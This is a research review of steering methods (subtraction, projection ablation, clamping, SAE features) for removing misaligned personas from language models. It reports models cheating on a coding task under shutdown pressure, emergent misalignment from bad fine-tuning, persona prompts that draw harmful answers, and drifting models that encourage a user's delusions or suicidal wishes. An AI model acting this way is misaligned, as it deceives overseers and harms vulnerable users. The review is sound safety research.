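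In Qwen, ordinary subtraction already removed almost all of the evil persona, so using the heads added little. The advantage in Llama is much larger, but some of it may come from the choice of layer. The comparison seems to have used layer 14 for every site because the attention step works best there, whereas earlier work had recommended layer 16 for the residual stream. The heads may also be harder to isolate in bigger models, since the researchers found them spread over several layers in Gemma-3-12B and Qwen3-30B. A system prompt caused the bad behaviour in all these tests, so the result may not extend to a model misaligned by fine-tuning.

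### Subtracting ordinary personality traits

Feng and colleagues subtracted each of their ten vectors from Qwen2.5-7B's activations at layer 20 with a coefficient of 1, meaning the full gap. The score for "calm" fell from 96.1 to 54.8. Six other traits fell by between 19 and 25 points, among them "outgoing" (45.4 to 23.2) and "compassionate" (90.8 to 71.8). Subtracting the full gap therefore weakened these traits but was far from removing them. Judge models from three companies gave nearly the same scores.

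The undesirable traits already had low scores. "Careless" fell from 2.8 to 0.7 and "self-interested" from 7.7 to 4.8, which is very little evidence about removing a bad persona from a model that has one. Feng and colleagues report that MMLU accuracy hardly changed (0.71 to 0.70), but they tested a version of their method that sets new coefficients for each prompt. On MMLU those coefficients were close to zero, so the result is almost no evidence about the side effects of a fixed subtraction.

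Bhandari and colleagues give fluency and capability alongside the trait. These are their results for subtraction in Llama-3-8B at α = 4, with the changes on MMLU and on ARC-Challenge, a set of hard science questions, in percentage points:

| Trait | Trait score (1–5) | Fluency (1–5) | MMLU | ARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 3.6 → 2.8 | 4.7 → 3.8 | −2.21 | −6 |
| Conscientiousness | 3.5 → 1.4 | 4.7 → 3.4 | −0.92 | 0 |
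| Extraversion | 2.7 → 1.5 | 5.0 → 4.3 | −0.92 | −2 |
| Agreeableness | 4.2 → 1.3 | 4.7 → 3.9 | +0.45 | 0 |
| Neuroticism | 1.6 → 1.0 | 4.3 → 5.0 | 0 | −4 |

Subtraction lowered fluency by 0.7 to 1.3 points for four of the five traits, although the researchers describe fluency as stable. The exception was neuroticism, the only one of the five that an assistant would be better off without. This fits the asymmetry that Izawa and colleagues found, since subtracting neuroticism moves the model towards its usual manner and subtracting any of the other four moves it away. If that is the reason, these losses overstate how much subtracting a bad persona would reduce fluency. Fluency was also a poor guide to capability. Subtracting conscientiousness reduced fluency the most but did not lower the ARC score, while subtracting neuroticism raised fluency and lowered the ARC score by 4 points, or 20 of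 the 500 questions.

### A direction that predicted cheating

A subtraction can also fail because the direction is wrong. *Emotion steering moves cheat* tests Gemma-2-2B, a small model, on an impossible coding task. The model is on its last attempt and faces shutdown if it fails, but it can cheat, for instance by setting a variable that marks the solution as verified. The author trained a linear classifier to predict whether the model was cheating from its activations during an answer. The classifier's direction separated cheating answers from the others well, so the author subtracted it from the layer 20 activations at every token in the prompt and response.

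Cheating barely changed. Two judge models scored the same answers:

| Condition | Cheating, by Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Cheating, by Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Verification variable | 80% → 70% | 33% → 33% |
| Verification variable, steered towards calm and confidence | 53% → 57% | 57% → 27% |
| Cached answers, steered towards calm and confidence | 20% → 27% | 38% → 40% |

The average change was 0 points for one judge and −9 for the other, and the −9 comes entirely from one cell. The edit was still strong enough to make the model more likely to describe the shortcut as a legitimate use of existing infrastructure, by 23 points according to one judge and 43 according to the other in the first condition.

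This is weak evidence on its own. LessWrong's automated screening rejected the post, each condition had only 30 to 50 answers, and the judges disagreed widely about how often the model cheated to begin with. The author estimates that a 20-point effect in a single condition could have gone unnoticed.

A different direction did reduce cheating. The author averaged activations over stories about AI agents acting with permission and over stories about agents acting without it, then took the difference between the two averages. At a coefficient of −0.10, a push of about 40 at layer 17, cheating fell by 5 to 45 points in seven of nine conditions, including a drop from 65% to 20%. This is still subtraction, because the coefficient is negative, although the post describes it as adding a direction and contrasts it with subtracting one, which didn't work. The two interventions differed in the source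 of the direction and the layer, and the source more likely explains the different results.

### Why a larger coefficient may not help

Let f(h) be the model's tendency to cheat, given its activation h at the edited layer. For a small push,

f(h − αv) ≈ f(h) − α(∇f·v)

where ∇f is the direction in which a change to h raises that tendency fastest. A classifier picks v so that the projection v·h differs between cheating and honest answers. It has no information about ∇f·v, which can be close to zero even when the classifier is very accurate. Increasing α then multiplies something close to zero, until the push is so large that it disrupts the model in general.

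This happens when the direction represents a by-product of the behaviour, because removing a by-product leaves the cause in place. An answer that is already cheating contains different words from an honest one, and a classifier can detect those words. In the cheating experiment, the projection peaked about halfway through the answers that cheated, which suggests that it reflected the cheating as the model wrote it.

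*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) comes closest to showing that no coefficient works. The researchers trained a classifier to predict how errors in a model's written reasoning affect its behaviour, then added the classifier's direction with coefficients from −10 to +10, over 11,556 generations. No setting turned one type of behaviour into another, and the direction did no better than random directions, but one of the three types had too few examples to tell. Steering along eight directions together at −10 changed 14 of 57 cases of another type, so part of the behaviour may depend on more than one direction.

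A direction can predict a behaviour well and still fail to steer it. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) compares directions for eagerness to use tools and for attitude to risk. The classifiers were about equally good (R² of 0.792 and 0.795), and the vectors were about equally long. The tool-use vector steered the model with an effect size of 0.39, while the risk vector never produced a positive effect and at some settings only suppressed behaviour. In *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026), one direction predicted whether a model would give in significantly better than chance, but removing it changed nothing.

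Directions computed from averages are a safer choice than directions taken from classifiers. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) compares a family of directions that includes the difference of averages, and finds that the best direction for steering lies closer to that difference than the best direction for prediction does. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) restricts classifiers to the directions that most affect later layers. The restricted classifiers' median accuracy fell only from 93.8% to 90.4%, but they steered much better, often about as well as a difference of averages. The ordinary classifiers had evidently relied in part on directions that later layers hardly use.

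Most persona directions are differences of averages, and *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) found that vectors of this kind had a mean effect of 0.124 on the target behaviour, compared with 0.001 for random vectors of the same length. But a vector built this way can still have little effect. In the cheating experiment, a permission vector rebuilt from a smaller, more tightly matched set of stories had a cosine similarity of 0.67 with the original but moved cheating by only 3 points between coefficients of −0.10 and +0.10. Another version, with a similarity of 0.60, moved it by 32 points. An experimenter can't tell such vectors apart by their geometry and has to test each one by steering with it. If a vector changes the trait score no more than a random vector of the same size does before coherence drops, changing the direction or the layer makes more sense than raising the coefficient.

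## How much misalignment does projecting the direction out remove?

Projection ablation has no coefficient to tune, so the experimenter chooses only which direction to remove and at which layers. Those choices seem to matter a lot. In fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-14B, one group removed nearly all of the misalignment this way, while another researcher removed about a third.

### Which layers to edit

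The most thorough option is to remove one direction at every layer, as Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) did in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* to stop chat models from refusing requests. But a direction computed at layer 24 may not match how the model represents the persona at layers 10 or 40.

An experimenter can instead compute a direction at each layer and remove it there. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) removes several directions together at every layer and token, because a direction rotates from one layer to the next. Directions computed this way fit each layer better, but removals at neighbouring layers can partly undo each other.

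Editing only a few layers disturbs the model least. It also leaves all the other layers free to rebuild the component.

### Removing nearly all of it

Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B on bad medical advice, after which it gave misaligned answers 11.25% of the time. They used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices called adapters. The model had only nine adapters, each of rank one, so each could only add a varying amount of one fixed direction to the residual stream. At each of the 48 layers, the researchers computed the difference between the average activations for misaligned and aligned answers.

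They then projected these directions out while the model generated answers. They also took a single direction from the nine-adapter model and removed it from a much larger fine-tune, with 336 adapters, that had learned from reckless sports advice. The table includes a further test on a model with just one adapter, which compares removal at one layer with removal at all of them:

| Model | What they removed | Misaligned before | Misaligned after |
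|---|---|---|---|
| Nine adapters, medical | Each layer's own direction | 11.25% | 0% |
| Nine adapters, medical | One direction at every layer | 11.25% | 1% |
| 336 adapters, sports | One direction from the nine-adapter model | 20.2% | 4.5% |
| One adapter | One direction at every layer | 17% | 0.25% |
| One adapter | The same direction at layer 24 only | 17% | 4% |

In the nine-adapter model, using a separate direction for each layer worked barely better than using one direction for all layers. The sports result is more surprising, because the direction came from a different fine-tune, trained on different data, and still removed 78% of the misalignment. Nadaf, reviewing this work, also cites a second transfer that removed 90%. These fine-tunes all started from the same released model, so the results show that different bad data pushes that model in a similar direction, but they don't show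 that a direction would work in another model family.

Projecting out the persona direction at layer 24 alone removed about three quarters of the misalignment in the one-adapter model, and doing so at every layer removed almost all of it. The adapter's output direction has a cosine similarity of only 0.04 with the persona direction at the same layer. Projecting the persona direction out of the adapter's own output therefore leaves 99.9% of that output's length, and it lowered misalignment only from 17% to 13%. But the changes that the two directions cause in later layers grow more alike, reaching a similarity of 0.42 by layer 40. Later layers probably turn part of the adapter's output into movement along the persona direction. This would explain why editing every layer works better, since it removes movement that appears after layer 24.

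### Removing a third of it

Nadaf took the directions from the original Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct model, without using any misaligned version. The model first generated an answer to each question under a neutral system prompt. It then processed the same answer twice more, once with a system prompt that described the writer as dangerously reckless and once with one that described the writer as cautious. Because the answer was identical both times, only the system prompts could cause the difference in activations. Nadaf repeated this for questions about medicine, finance, sports and code, and at each of layers 18, 24 and 30 kept up to four directions that captured most of the difference.

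Nadaf projected these directions out of a published misaligned model while it generated answers, and separately did so throughout a fresh fine-tune on risky financial advice. For the fresh fine-tune, Nadaf switched the projection off before testing, so its score reflects what the weights had learned. These are the rates of misaligned answers:

| When the projection acts | No projection | Persona subspace | Random subspace |
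|---|---|---|---|
| While generating answers | 27.9% | 17.7% | 28.2% |
| Throughout fine-tuning | 27.7% | 0.0% | 27.5% |

Projecting out the persona subspace during generation removed 36.0% of the misalignment, while projecting out the random subspace raised it by 1.6%. The effect is therefore specific to the persona directions, but its size is uncertain, with a 95% interval of 16.6% to 51.9%.

The result is modest even though the directions can strongly influence the model. When Nadaf added the leading direction at each of the three layers to the untouched model, misaligned answers rose from none at the weakest setting to 45.4%, with at least 98% of answers still coherent. A random vector of the same length produced no misaligned answers. The subspace can therefore cause more misalignment than the fine-tuned model shows, yet removing it from that model leaves most of the misalignment in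 place.

*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* found a similar mismatch when subtracting sparse autoencoder features. Subtracting the features that most strongly induced misalignment in Qwen and Gemma 2 did not realign misaligned versions of those models across medical, legal and security data. Subtracting another Gemma 2 feature, for megalomaniacal declarations, brought the misalignment rate close to 1%. This suggests that a direction that can cause a behaviour may not be the one that causes it in a particular fine-tuned model.

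Another of Nadaf's tests fits this reading. In a model made misaligned with a single steering direction, projecting the subspace out at generation time left no misaligned answers among 2,800. If that direction lay inside the subspace, this result is almost guaranteed, because the projection removes exactly what the steering added. Fine-tuning, by contrast, changes many weights and can produce misalignment in more than one way.

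### Prevention during fine-tuning, and its price

When Nadaf removed the same subspace at the same three layers throughout fine-tuning, none of the 2,100 answers from three training runs was misaligned. Average coherence rose from 85.9 to 96.3, so incoherent text does not explain the result. The misalignment rate was also zero at a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through training. After a second pass through the data, it was 0.024% with the projection and 25.3% without it. With sports advice as the training data, it was zero with the projection and 25.9% without it.

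But the model also stopped giving the bad financial advice it had been trained to give. The rate of such advice fell from 0.902 to 0.000, while projecting out the random subspace left it at 0.894. Before the run, Nadaf had required the projected model to stay within five percentage points of the ordinary fine-tune, so the intervention failed that test badly.

This loss is hard to interpret, because the judge scores the narrow behaviour on the same alignment scale as the broad misalignment. Anything that raises alignment everywhere will push a bad adviser's score on the narrow behaviour to zero. For the same reason, Nadaf gives no weight to a harmless fine-tune that kept its task perfectly under the projection. Reckless financial advice is also arguably part of the bad persona, in which case no projection could remove the persona and keep the advice. The result is also consistent with a less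 welcome explanation, that the projected model can no longer represent a bad character at all.

The projection might also have worked by damaging the ordinary assistant. The persona subspace has an average cosine similarity of 0.565 with Lu and colleagues' assistant direction. Removing a direction with that much overlap would remove roughly a third of an activation's component along the assistant direction (0.565² is 0.32). To test this, Nadaf removed the assistant direction from the subspace and repeated the fine-tune, projecting out only what remained. Misalignment was still 0.0%, and average alignment was 92.4, compared with 34.0 for the ordinary fine-tune, so the overlap isn't what prevents misalignment during training. Nadaf ran this control only for training, so the drop from 27.9% to 17.7% at generation time could still be partly due to the overlap.

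Two variations on the weights did much worse. In the first, Nadaf projected the subspace out of the gradient, which determines how each weight changes during training, instead of out of the activations. Misalignment was 26.6%, against 26.7% without the projection. In the second, Nadaf built the projection into a model's weights after training, the permanent form of ablation described earlier, and then injected the persona direction. Bringing misalignment back took as strong a push as in the unedited model. This test compared the probabilities of prepared answers and did not score free text, so it is weaker evidence about behaviour. When Nadaf extracted the persona directions again from the edited model, about 97% of them lay inside the subspace that the edit was meant to clear, so some part of the network must still have been adding to it.

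### Why the two results differ

Both groups removed directions from fine-tuned versions of the same base model at generation time, yet their results range from 36% to 100%. Nadaf suggests that the low figure may arise because a trained model expresses misalignment by other routes, or because the generation-time edit is weaker. The data can't distinguish between these explanations. A comparison with Soligo and colleagues' experiments narrows the possibilities, but what follows is inference because no experiment here changed one factor at a time.

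The number of directions removed can't explain why Nadaf's method reduced misalignment less than Soligo and colleagues' did. Nadaf removed up to four directions at each edited layer and Soligo and colleagues removed one, so Nadaf's reduction should have been larger.

The models differ more. A fine-tune with nine rank-one adapters has few ways to misbehave, so its misalignment may be unusually easy to remove. But the sports model had 336 adapters, seven for each of the 48 layers, and projecting out one direction from another model still removed 78% of its misalignment. The published recipe that Nadaf followed also adapts seven kinds of matrix, so a more complex fine-tune may account for part of the gap, but probably not most of it.

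Limited layer coverage is a more likely cause. Nadaf edited only three of 48 layers, and the layers after 30 could rebuild whatever the last edit had removed. However, editing layer 24 alone removed about three quarters of the misalignment in the one-adapter model, twice as much as Nadaf's three edits. That model is an easy case, since its bad behaviour enters the residual stream at one place and along one direction. In a model with adapters at every layer, later adapters keep adding new contributions after the edit, so editing only some layers should leave more of the misalignment in place.

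The source of the direction probably also matters. Soligo and colleagues compared misaligned answers with aligned ones, so their direction reflects what changes when a model gives misaligned answers. Nadaf's directions reflect what a model represents, before fine-tuning, when a prompt calls the writer reckless, which may be only part of what fine-tuning later strengthens. The zero-point problem could add to the shortfall if ordinary answers don't lie at zero along these directions.

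Other work gives mixed evidence on how much it matters which model the direction comes from. Herbster and colleagues took an honesty direction from an ordinary Llama model and applied it to the financially misaligned version. Steering lowered the 40.7% rate of misaligned answers and restored part of the lost alignment score, so a direction from an ordinary model can work on a misaligned one. But they used their target and mirror rules, which, unlike projection, can move a token past zero along the direction. Drake and Eberstadt found that a direction from an insecure-code model did not remove the misalignment of a model trained on medical advice, although the medical model's own direction did.

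The raw rates are hard to compare because the two studies scored answers differently. Soligo and colleagues used GPT-4o as the judge and a short list of questions. Nadaf used a Qwen model as the judge, added a wider set of questions, left out answers close to the training topic, and averaged within each group of related questions before averaging across groups. Including the on-topic answers and averaging over individual answers raises Nadaf's rate from 45.4% to 58.3%. Scoring affects a percentage reduction less, since the same method is used before and after the edit, and differences in scoring alone seem unlikely to turn a near-total reduction into a reduction of a third.

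A single rate may also hide which misaligned behaviours remain. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) tracked eight kinds of misaligned behaviour across 8 open models and 13 fine-tuning datasets, and found that models with similar overall rates can behave very differently. Nadaf's 36% could mean that misaligned behaviour weakened generally, or that some kinds nearly disappeared while others continued.

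The most plausible explanation is that the number of layers and the source of the direction or subspace both matter. To separate the two effects, one test could remove Nadaf's subspace at all 48 layers and another could remove the direction from Soligo and colleagues at only layers 18, 24 and 30, with the same judge scoring the same misaligned model in both. Until those tests are run, the 36% figure is better evidence about one subspace at three layers than about projection in general.

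### No strength setting

If subtraction damages the text, an experimenter can lower α. If projection damages it, they have to remove fewer directions or edit fewer layers, or else remove only part of the component, which is no longer ablation.

Projecting the direction out at more layers works roughly like steering more strongly, with a similar trade-off between reducing misalignment and preserving coherence. In Drake and Eberstadt's test on a medically misaligned 32-billion-parameter model, projection within one band of layers cut misalignment from 21.4% to 9.8% without a loss of coherence. Projection at all layers cut it to 3.1% but lowered coherence. They counted incoherent answers as not misaligned, so incoherent answers may account for some of the drop to 3.1%.

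Projection also sets a token's component along v to zero regardless of why that component is large. A token in a sincere threat and a token in a line of dialogue may have equally large components along v, and projection removes both.

### Villains and other legitimate uses

The bad persona direction is partly a direction for bad characters. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) shows this by adding an "evil" direction to a model and asking it to continue neutral sentences. When one sentence described a person who discovers a flaw in a system, the steered model wrote that the person longs to use the flaw to wreak havoc and seize absolute power. A judge gave the passage 90.1 out of 100 for evil and 87.9 for coherence. The passage would be alarming as an assistant's own plan but acceptable in pulp fiction. Removing the direction may well make the model worse at writing such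 characters for a novelist.

It is unknown whether projection takes this ability away. Nadaf had a test of whether a model can still portray a capable bad author on request, but ran neither that test nor a general capability test on the projected model. The nearest evidence comes from a related intervention, which stopped fine-tuning from changing the weights along eight directions that misaligned models use. This lowered the score for portraying a bad author from 9.31 to 3.50 but reduced broad misalignment only a little. The same constraint on random directions left the score at 9.56. These are directions in the weights, and Nadaf did not measure how far they overlap with the projected subspace, so the results suggest only that projection might also reduce this ability.

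Models already write villains badly, so a fair test of whether projection harms this ability would compare the projected model with the same model unedited. *Too Good to be Bad* (2025) ranks models on playing villains and finds that general ability predicts it poorly. The best villain, GLM-4.6, came only tenth on a general leaderboard. Models with strong safety training got the largest drop in scores when the part was a villain, and they often replaced a schemer's manipulation with plain aggression. An alignment score can't replace a test of villain writing, because a model that refuses to write villains, or writes only harmless ones, would score well.

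The drawbacks also depend on when the projection acts. If it acts at generation time, an operator can switch it off for a request that calls for a villain, but someone then has to decide which requests are really fiction, and a malicious user can claim to be writing a novel. If fine-tuning under the projection removes a model's ability to write villains, the operator has nothing to switch off, and restoring the ability would probably take more training.

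## What does clamping hold in place, and how is the limit chosen?

Whereas projection ablation always removes the whole component, a clamp needs a limit, and a sensible choice depends on what the direction measures.

### The Assistant Axis

Lu and colleagues measure how close a model is to its ordinary character rather than to a bad one. They had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B play 275 roles, including gamer and oracle, with five system prompts and 240 questions for each role. The models also answered these questions as the ordinary assistant. A judge model selected the answers that really expressed the role, and Lu and colleagues averaged the residual stream over the tokens of those answers to get one vector per role. The Assistant Axis is the average vector for the ordinary assistant minus the average of the vectors for roles that the model had fully taken on.

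They also looked for the direction along which the role vectors differ most. The ordinary assistant was almost at one end, near roles such as evaluator and consultant, and bards and ghosts were at the other. At each model's middle layer, this direction had a cosine similarity of more than 0.71 with the Assistant Axis. These models' characters apparently differ mainly in how much they resemble the usual assistant.

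Distance from the assistant only partly predicts harm, though. In one experiment, the models played a role for one turn and then received a harmful question. The lower the projection of the first answer, the more often the second answer was harmful, with a correlation of 0.39 to 0.52. But the angel and demon roles were about equally far from the assistant, and the demon gave more harmful answers. The axis is still useful for clamping because harmful answers were very rare near its assistant end. A floor on the projection can keep a model in that region even if nobody knows which bad character it would otherwise have become.

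The floor also restrains harmless characters. *Many Are My Names* (2026) builds a similar direction from assistant and role-play answers, but treats it only as a measuring scale, not as a unique assistant direction. Features that steer a model between assistant answers and storytelling also moved it along this scale. A model may use some of the same mechanisms to tell a story and to play a character, so a floor along the axis could also affect ordinary fiction.

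### Choosing the floor

Despite its name, the "activation capping" of Lu and colleagues sets a minimum for the model's projection onto the Assistant Axis. To choose this minimum, τ, they measured the projections of 912,000 answers, some ordinary and some role-play. They tried the 1st, 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles and compared how much each reduced harmful answers and how much it lowered scores on capability tests. The 25th percentile gave the best trade-off. It is also close to the ordinary assistant's average projection, so the method keeps the projection from falling below a value typical of the assistant.

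That last fact seems inconsistent with the direction of the axis. Nearly all the roles lie further from the assistant end than the assistant does, so its average should be near the top of the distribution, not a quarter of the way up. The researchers most likely counted percentiles down from the assistant end. A floor at the 25th percentile would change only the quarter of answers least like the assistant if percentiles are counted from the bottom, but three quarters of all answers if they are counted from the top. Anyone who copies the method can avoid the ambiguity by checking that τ is close to the average projection of ordinary answers.

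A floor placed there also affects ordinary answers. If they are spread evenly around their average, about half fall below it, and the floor raises them. The pushes should be small, since these answers are already close to τ, but the clamp acts in most conversations.

Meek and colleagues instead choose their thresholds to change the model's desired reasoning as little as possible. They cap unwanted content and use a floor only to make the model refer to its written specification, which it would not otherwise mention while reasoning. A reasonable rule of thumb for personas is likewise to cap a bad trait that is present and use a floor to restore a good character that has faded. In both cases, a stricter threshold has a stronger effect but changes more of the text.

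Lu and colleagues also varied the position and width of the block of adjacent layers they clamped. They tried blocks of 4, 8 and 16 layers in Qwen and 8, 16 and 24 in Llama, and the middle width worked best in both models. The final settings clamp layers 46 to 53 of Qwen's 64 and layers 56 to 71 of Llama's 80, so the floor applies late in the network but not in the last several layers. Meek and colleagues clamp a single layer. The two groups worked on different models and behaviours, so it isn't clear whether clamping a block of layers is necessary in general.

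### Fewer harmful answers at no measured cost

The main test used 1,100 pairings of a harmful question with a prompt that assigns the model a character likely to comply. With the floor applied at every token, harmful answers fell by nearly 60%. Lu and colleagues found no loss of performance on four benchmarks:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Problems |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Following instructions | 541 |
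| MMLU Pro | General knowledge | 1,400 |
| GSM8K | Mathematics | 1,000 |
| EQ-Bench | Emotional intelligence | 171 |

Some settings even raised scores slightly on some of these.

A 60% reduction still leaves far more harmful answers than the models give without a persona prompt. Without the floor, persona prompts drew harmful answers 65.3% to 88.5% of the time, depending on the model. Cutting those rates by 60% would leave roughly 26% to 35%. When the models received similar questions without a persona prompt, they gave harmful answers 0.5% to 4.5% of the time.

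The researchers chose the layers and the threshold using these same prompts and benchmarks, so the result comes from the best setting they tried and would probably be a little worse in a fresh test. The difference is unlikely to be large, because they used 1,100 prompts and tried fairly few settings.

The choice of benchmarks is a bigger limitation. Lu and colleagues found that well-defined tasks and technical questions keep a model near the assistant end, so a floor has little effect on a mathematics test. Requests to write in a particular author's voice push the projection down to where the floor acts, but none of the four benchmarks tests creative writing or role-play. The finding of no loss therefore applies mainly to tasks where we would expect the least loss.

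The models in this test were ordinary released ones, so all of the bad behaviour came from the prompt. A floor might work just as well on a model that fine-tuning has made misaligned, but the experiment provides no direct evidence of that. Lu and colleagues caution that some of the assistant's character may be stored in the weights without showing up in the activations. None of their models was a frontier model or was trained to reason at length before answering.

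### Conversations that drift

A model can also leave its usual character without anyone trying to make it, which Lu and colleagues call persona drift. They measured it by having other language models play the user in 100 conversations of up to 15 turns in each of four areas. The tested models stayed close to the assistant end during help with coding and writing, but their projections fell well below that in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about AI.

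The user's latest message predicted much of where the next answer would lie on the axis (R² between 0.53 and 0.77) but little of the change from the previous answer (R² of 0.10). Drift therefore seems to depend more on what the user has just said than on earlier drift. A clamp suits this pattern because it acts on each token's current projection without tracking the conversation.

The researchers then replayed a handful of conversations that had gone wrong, with the same user messages and the floor switched on:

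- A user came to believe that Qwen was conscious and that together they were uncovering something new. The original model encouraged this even after the user mentioned a worried family. With the floor, it hedged and nudged the user towards healthier behaviour.
- A user confided in Qwen and withdrew from other people. The original model promised to be a constant companion, and missed a possible allusion to suicide. With the floor, it stayed supportive but suggested contact with others.
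- A distressed user grew attached to Llama, which eventually endorsed the user's wish to leave the world behind. With the floor, it recognised the signs of serious distress.

In a fourth conversation, Qwen accepted an unethical role at the start. Its projection fell when the user asked about the character's background and rose when the user asked for ordinary explanations. After enough explanations, it refused the next harmful question in half of the reruns, even without a floor. With the floor on, Qwen still took the role but refused or redirected the harmful requests.

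These cases show that the floor can change the outcome of long conversations, which the test with persona prompts doesn't measure. They can't show how often, because Lu and colleagues picked conversations that had already failed. Replaying fixed user messages keeps the comparison controlled but makes it artificial, since a real user might have calmed down or pushed harder after a more careful answer. The researchers don't present the new answers as the best way to respond to a user at risk.

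### The "toxic persona" feature

The other kind of clamp acts on a sparse autoencoder feature. The best-known persona feature comes from *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, by Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI. They trained an autoencoder with 2.1 million features on the middle layer of GPT-4o's base model. They compared each feature's average activation on 44 prompts that tend to bring out misaligned answers, before and after fine-tuning on bad advice or insecure code. They then steered with 1,000 candidate features and selected the ten that best controlled misalignment.

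The "toxic persona" feature was the strongest of the ten. In ordinary text, it is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. It is also active on prompts that ask a model to adopt a transgressive persona. Its peak activation separates these prompts from harmless ones with an accuracy score of 0.96, where 0.5 is chance. Steering towards the feature makes GPT-4o answer like a comically evil character.

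The researchers added a multiple of this feature's decoder vector to the activation at every token instead of clamping the feature. A positive multiple was used to cause misalignment and a negative one to suppress it. They measured the multiple as a fraction of a typical activation's length, tried values up to 0.75 in steps of 0.05, and kept the largest within their 10% limit on incoherent answers. Within that limit, negative steering suppressed misalignment in models fine-tuned on insecure code and on several kinds of bad advice. They also resampled incoherent answers when scoring misalignment, so incoherence shouldn't explain the drop.

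This is good evidence that the direction matters but poor evidence about clamping, because a clamp at zero removes only what the feature contributes. On most tokens, that is probably less than the researchers subtracted, which would make the clamp the weaker intervention.

Clamping a single feature may not be enough. Steering GPT-4o towards the toxic persona feature made it recommend more illegal acts but did not make it less factual, while steering it towards a feature for sarcasm and satire did cause factual errors. Different fine-tuning datasets also strengthened different sets of features. In small Llama and Qwen models, setting ten misalignment-related features to zero at a single layer made misaligned answers much rarer and kept the text coherent, but some misalignment remained.

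### Bringing back the assistant

*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, from August 2026, extends this work to four open models and gives the rates before and after steering. It also steers by addition at every token. Besides subtracting bad features, the researchers added back good ones that fine-tuning had weakened. These are their results for models trained on bad medical advice:

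| Model | Feature they strengthened | Misaligned before | Misaligned after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Claims about being an assistant | 22.92% | 1.67% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Warnings about safety and consent | 20.74% | 2.50% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Polite uncertainty | 27.50% | 1.25% |

The last column represents only a few answers, since each test had eight questions with 30 answers each. The researchers chose these features from about 30 candidates per model, so selection may account for some of the improvement. Models fine-tuned on bad security advice were harder to repair.

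Steering did not reduce incoherence, and the researchers take this as a sign that it acts specifically on misalignment rather than on answer quality in general. They also compared their features with 50 random ones per model to see which could cause misalignment, and the random ones almost never did. That comparison doesn't show whether steering by the same amount in a random direction would also have suppressed misalignment, which is the control needed to evaluate steering as a repair.

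OpenAI's December 2025 paper *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* reports an even cleaner repair in GPT-4o. The feature that bad-advice training weakened most is normally strongest at the marker that opens the assistant's turn. Adding its vector at every token, scaled to 0.4 times the median activation length, brought both misalignment and incoherence below 1% in all of the misaligned models. Steering with any other feature that repaired the models raised incoherence.

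Many of these assistant features could repair a misaligned model, but subtracting them from the original model did little to misalign it. The bad persona features could be used to do both. OpenAI concludes that bad persona features drive misalignment and assistant features protect against it. If so, clamping bad features to zero is only a partial fix, because it can't restore a protective feature that fine-tuning has weakened. A floor on that feature could, and a floor along the Assistant Axis may work for a similar reason.

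### What the autoencoder leaves out

With aᵢ for the activation of feature i, dᵢ for its decoder vector, b for a constant vector and e for the reconstruction error, the full activation is

h = b + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + e

The reconstruction error can be large. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained autoencoders with up to 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet. The reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations, so up to 35% could be missing. *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* cites earlier measurements in which the error falls as the number of features grows, but levels off above zero.

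With errors this large, a clamp that didn't add e back would change the activation at every token, including those where the feature is inactive. Both studies of persona features avoid this by adding a vector directly to the original activation.

### Is clamping gentler because it acts less often?

When the autoencoder's reconstruction error is preserved, setting a feature to zero does nothing on tokens where the feature is inactive, which is nearly all of them. GPT-4o's autoencoder allows only 64 of its 2.1 million features to be active at once, so the average feature is active on about one token in 33,000. If this clamp does less damage than additive steering, the reason may be that it seldom acts. The comparison would then be unfair to subtraction, which changes the activations at every token, and would show little about whether features are better directions than differences of averages.

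One reply is that projection ablation is also conditional, since it removes the token's own projection and does nothing where that is zero. On this view, projection ablation should also be fairly harmless unless the persona is present, and additive steering is the only one of the three methods that is unconditional.

That is true of the formula, but a projection is almost never exactly zero, even where the feature is silent. Taking the dot product of h with feature 1's decoder vector, scaled to length one, gives

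d₁·h = a₁ + a₂(d₁·d₂) + a₃(d₁·d₃) + … + d₁·(b + e)

The clamp removes only a₁, whereas projecting out d₁ removes the whole sum, including what comes from other features whose decoder vectors overlap with d₁. Suppose the toxic persona feature is inactive on a line of dry humour, but three sarcasm features are active at 4 each, and each has a cosine similarity of 0.3 with it. They add 3.6 to the projection onto d₁. Projecting out d₁ would subtract that 3.6, while the clamp would change nothing. Such overlap is plausible, because the ten misalignment features in GPT-4o overlap with one another much more than random features do.

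That difference could favour either method. If the overlap is incidental, projection damages harmless text, but if the related features are part of the bad persona, the clamp misses them. Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) mentions projection and conditional steering as untested alternatives to its own additive method, and notes that projection would affect several correlated features at once. It also raises the concern that adding a constant might produce internal states unlike any the model normally has. In its experiments, capability held up over a moderate range of strengths and then dropped sharply.

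Experiments on refusal support the idea that steering constantly harms a model's performance. *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) amplifies features that make a model refuse unsafe requests. This made the models more resistant to attacks but lowered their benchmark scores, even on safe inputs. Refusals did not cause the drop, since the benchmark answers contained none. The paper suggests steering only under certain conditions as a possible remedy. Khoriaty and Shportko (2025), in *Don’t Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning*, report encouraging results with a conditional clamp meant to stop Gemma-2-2B from answering questions about weapons of mass destruction while preserving its performance on harmless ones. Neither experiment concerns personas, and amplifying a feature differs from zeroing it, so the results only make the explanation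 plausible.

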